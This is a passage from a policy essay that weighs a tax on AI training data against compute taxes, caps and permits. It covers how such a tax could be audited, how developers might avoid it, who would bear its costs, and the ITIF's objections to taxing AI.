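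Taxes have another advantage when there are many independent producers, because those who can cut cheaply will cut more. This advantage is small for AI, where a handful of companies use similar chips and methods. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that the same rule can guide a country acting alone, which should compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits.

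For text in particular, the choice between a tax and a cap matters less when the tax rate is high, because developers then have little room left to cut and the tax works almost like a cap. Neither a tax nor a cap on tokens would cover reinforcement learning.

### Checking what developers declare

Sammet and Wale propose that developers write a risk analysis for each project, stating the planned model size and amount of data. Every model would carry a record of the volume and type of data used to train it, including data from earlier training. Researchers would keep lab books, as chemists do. GPU servers would log who trained which network and how much data passed through, and the servers' owners would keep the logs for at least a year. The state would treat disabling the logs as serious tax evasion.

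*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) points out that data is hard to govern because its owners often cannot keep others from using it. Among other measures, it recommends that developers and data vendors report their datasets and that vendors check who their customers are. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists data brokers among the possible payers of a data tax. Taxing brokers would give officials sales records to compare with developers' declarations, but there would be no such records for scraped pages, which have no seller.

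Existing disclosure laws don't require figures precise enough to calculate a tax. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template lets them report the amount of text in broad bands, and the top band covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. Datasets of 33 trillion and 330 trillion tokens would fall in the same band, although at $10 per million tokens the tax would be $330 million on the first and $3.3 billion on the second. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly but allows them to give the number of data points as a range or an estimate.

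The state would also have to define a token. Developers choose their own vocabularies, and a vocabulary with longer tokens would split the same text into fewer tokens. Counting bytes avoids this problem, but in the most common text encoding a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

Compute records offer a partial check. Rearranging C ≈ 6ND gives the number of tokens processed:

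D ≈ C / 6N

A run of 10²⁵ operations on a model that uses 49 billion parameters per token must have processed about 34 trillion tokens. An inspector could use this calculation to check a tax on every token processed. It is much less useful for a tax on unique tokens, because processing 17 trillion tokens twice would take the same number of operations.

*The Conscience Fallacy* similarly argues that computing records show that a company trained a model, but not what data it used. It describes two tests that do not rely on the developer's word. Publishers can plant canary tokens, which are strings that appear nowhere else, and later check whether a model recognises them. In dataset inference, an auditor tests whether a model predicts a collection of text better than similar text it could not have been trained on. Either test can expose a dataset that a developer failed to declare, but neither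 gives the total number of tokens used in training.

Hausenloy and colleagues also discuss proof of training data. In one version, the developer gives an inspector its data and copies of the model saved at regular points during training. The inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that each produces the next saved copy. If the developer used undeclared text in 5% of the stretches, rerunning 60 random stretches would catch it about 95% of the time. For a run divided into 10,000 stretches, this would add 0.6% to the computing bill. It would be harder to persuade companies to show inspectors their data and the parameters of their best models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses audits for a different purpose, finding training data that could give a model dangerous abilities. An inspector checking for undeclared text would see that data too.

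### Ways round the tax

The state could close some of these escape routes by taxing access to its market. It would charge any company that offers a model to customers in the country, based on the amount of text used to train the model, wherever the training took place. Avi-Yonah favours taxing AI by the location of its users because servers and programmers move more easily than large groups of consumers.

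A charge on collecting text would miss the copies that developers already hold. A tax on each training run would cover training on those copies, but not models finished before the tax began. A market-access tax could cover these older models if it applied to every model on sale after a certain date, though companies would object to paying for training that was untaxed when they did it.

**Training in another country.** Sending text across borders costs almost nothing, and a developer can rent chips abroad. Another of Sammet and Wale's readers pointed out that a developer could use an Amazon server in a permissive country. President Trump has suggested one response. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers*, reports that on 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres abroad, but gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff.

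A market-access tax would remove most of the benefit of moving training abroad. Inspectors might have no right to enter a foreign data centre, so the state could presume that the developer had used a large number of tokens, such as 100 trillion, unless it proved that it had used less. At $10 per million tokens, a developer that had used 33 trillion would save $670 million by proving it.

Several countries might then tax the same text. To avoid this, each could charge a share of the tax equal to its share of the developer's sales. But if the only country taking part had 20% of the sales, the effective rate would fall from $10 to $2 per million tokens. A developer could also avoid the tax by keeping a model for its own research and not selling access, which is a serious gap for people who worry about AI that automates AI research.

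**Splitting a model into parts.** When a reader suggested that developers could avoid the tax by splitting a model, Sammet and Wale asked whether this would work for a system close to AGI, since a model may need to be large during training to learn complex things. Splitting saves tax mainly if the rate rises with size or each model gets its own exemption. Suppose a developer would owe $1 billion on a training run before a $200 million exemption, so it pays $800 million. If it divides the run into four equal parts, each with its own exemption, it pays $50 million on each, or $200 million in total. A market-access tax would prevent this if it treated all the models behind one product as a single model.

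**Relabelling text as synthetic.** For some purposes, Faivre and Cen suggest basing a tax on the number of training samples that are not synthetic. A developer could avoid such a tax without lying by having a model paraphrase every page, which would cost perhaps 20 cents per million tokens and save the $10 tax. Taxing all text at the same rate would stop this, but it would also cover the trillions of tokens that models write during reinforcement learning, making it more like a tax on compute. Taxing market access would not help, because the problem is what counts as data.

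**Distillation from a taxed model.** A developer that trains on 1 trillion tokens of another model's output would owe $10 million, even if that model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The state could also tax the developer on those 33 trillion tokens, but if ten small companies trained on the same model's output, each would be taxed on the same 33 trillion.

Value-added tax offers a better pattern. A shop can subtract the tax its suppliers already paid, and a developer could similarly subtract the tax already paid on a model it distilled. A company that distilled an untaxed foreign model would owe the full amount. In principle, a market-access tax with this rule would stop companies from avoiding the tax through distillation. But officials would still have to detect the distillation, which is hard because a chatbot's answers look much like any other text.

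### Who would pay

A flat tax per token would raise the cost of small models by a far larger percentage than that of large ones. The table compares it with a compute tax that raises the same $500 million from a frontier run of about 10²⁶ operations. The comparison uses the earlier computing price of $139 million for a run of that size.

| Training run | Computing cost | Data tax at $10 per million tokens | Compute tax |
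|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model: 330 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | $139 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Large open model: 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | $9 million | $150 million | $32 million |
| Academic experiment: 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | $1,250 | $1 million | $4,500 |

The academic experiment is the same size as those Fan and colleagues ran to test the effect of opt-outs. A data tax would make the experiment about 800 times as expensive, but would raise the frontier developer's cost less than fivefold. Basing the tax on data multiplied by parameters, as Sammet and Wale do, removes most of this difference. Exempting the first trillion tokens would remove the academics' whole tax bill and save a frontier developer only $10 million.

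It would do little for the large open model, whose developer would still owe $140 million. Developers who give their models away have no sales to cover that. A market-access tax could charge the companies that sell access to an open model, but if the first company to offer it had to pay the whole tax on its training, each would wait for another to go first. Dividing the tax among the companies in proportion to their sales would be fairer, but the charge would then depend partly on revenue.

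Faivre and Cen also warn that taxing every kind of training could discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own purposes, including in ways that improve the models.

Large incumbents would probably cope best because they have cash, customers and untaxed older models. Faivre and Cen note that companies may pass a tax on through higher prices, which can be useful if the tax is partly meant to reduce demand. But a tax on training is a one-off cost that doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it may raise prices mainly by keeping out competitors.

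For someone who wants to slow AI, having fewer competitors could mean less racing and fewer companies to supervise, but it would also strengthen the companies whose models cause the most concern. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, worry that a few companies could build AGI with nobody able to check their power.

### Taxing compute or requiring a permit

| Test | Data tax | Compute tax | Permit for the largest runs |
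|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the danger? | Poorly | Better, since it includes reinforcement learning | Depends on what the authority examines |
| Does it suit a few frontier developers? | No | Only with a high exemption | Yes |
| Can officials measure it? | With difficulty | Yes, from chips and electricity | Partly, since judging safety takes expertise |
| Does training abroad escape it? | Yes, unless the state taxes market access | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, unless the state bars unlicensed models or other countries join |
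| Does distillation weaken it? | Yes | Yes | Less, if the authority tests the finished model |

A compute tax is closer to what governments already do. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that proposals in the US Congress include an excise tax on the energy used by data centres, and Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied to data centres' electricity use. But taxes meant to cover environmental costs would barely slow a frontier run. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, a run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 69 million kilowatt-hours, so the tax would be $3.6 million, less than 3% of the computing bill.

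Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that compute taxes would distort investment while people are still the economy's main consumers. They prefer taxes on the final use of AI, which governments can collect through existing sales taxes. But they are considering how to raise revenue, whereas a corrective tax is meant to change investment, and they explicitly leave out taxes meant to reduce existential risk.

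Tradable permits would fix the total amount of compute and let companies buy and sell shares of it. Bornstein and Bedi propose a system of this kind to make AI more efficient and help smaller companies. Many carbon markets give permits away so that companies do not move abroad. One method, called grandfathering, bases each company's allowance on its past use:

allowance = γ × past use

If companies get permits for 90% of the operations they used last year, a company that used 5 × 10²⁶ gets permits for 4.5 × 10²⁶, and a newcomer gets none. Benchmarking instead gives more permits to companies that produce more, which keeps them from leaving but also lets the total grow.

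Trading also creates a problem for anyone worried about the first dangerous model, because one company could buy everyone else's permits and train a single enormous model while the industry stayed within its limit. Who holds the permits does not matter for carbon, which does the same harm wherever companies emit it. Requiring a permit for each large training run would prevent this concentration and let the authority ask about security and safety tests as well as size. But the authority, like any licensing body, could make bad judgements or become too close to the companies it supervises.

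Data records could still be useful in such a system, though the content of the data would matter more than the number of tokens. An authority that used compute to decide which training runs to examine could ask what the developer planned to train on and look more closely at text likely to teach dangerous skills.

### The case against slowing AI with a tax

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes any tax on AI computing. Two of the arguments in its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* also apply to a data tax.

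One objection is that AI investment would move abroad. ITIF points to growing interest in building data centres in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and expects an American tax to weaken the country's lead without doing much to slow AI worldwide. A market-access tax weakens this argument only for companies that need American customers.

The other argument is that a tax could delay economic growth. The Congressional Budget Office projects that American productivity will grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas in the 1960s it often grew by more than 3%. ITIF expects AI and automation to play a central part in any return to the higher rate. If AI could raise growth from 1.4% to 3% and a tax delayed this by a year, output would be about 1.6% lower than otherwise, or roughly $470 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Over ten years that comes to $4.7 trillion, not counting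 any delayed medical advances.

ITIF does not weigh this loss against the risk of catastrophe. Assuming a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, as in the earlier example, the year's delay would be worth the loss if it cut the probability of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. Whether people find that plausible will depend on how large they think the risk is and how well they expect safety researchers to use the year.

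A data tax that developers could easily avoid would cost the economy little, but it would also do little to slow frontier AI. ITIF also worries that a broad compute tax would raise costs for users such as drug developers, weather forecasters and banks looking for fraud. A permit required only for the largest training runs would not affect most of their work, although they would wait longer for better general models.
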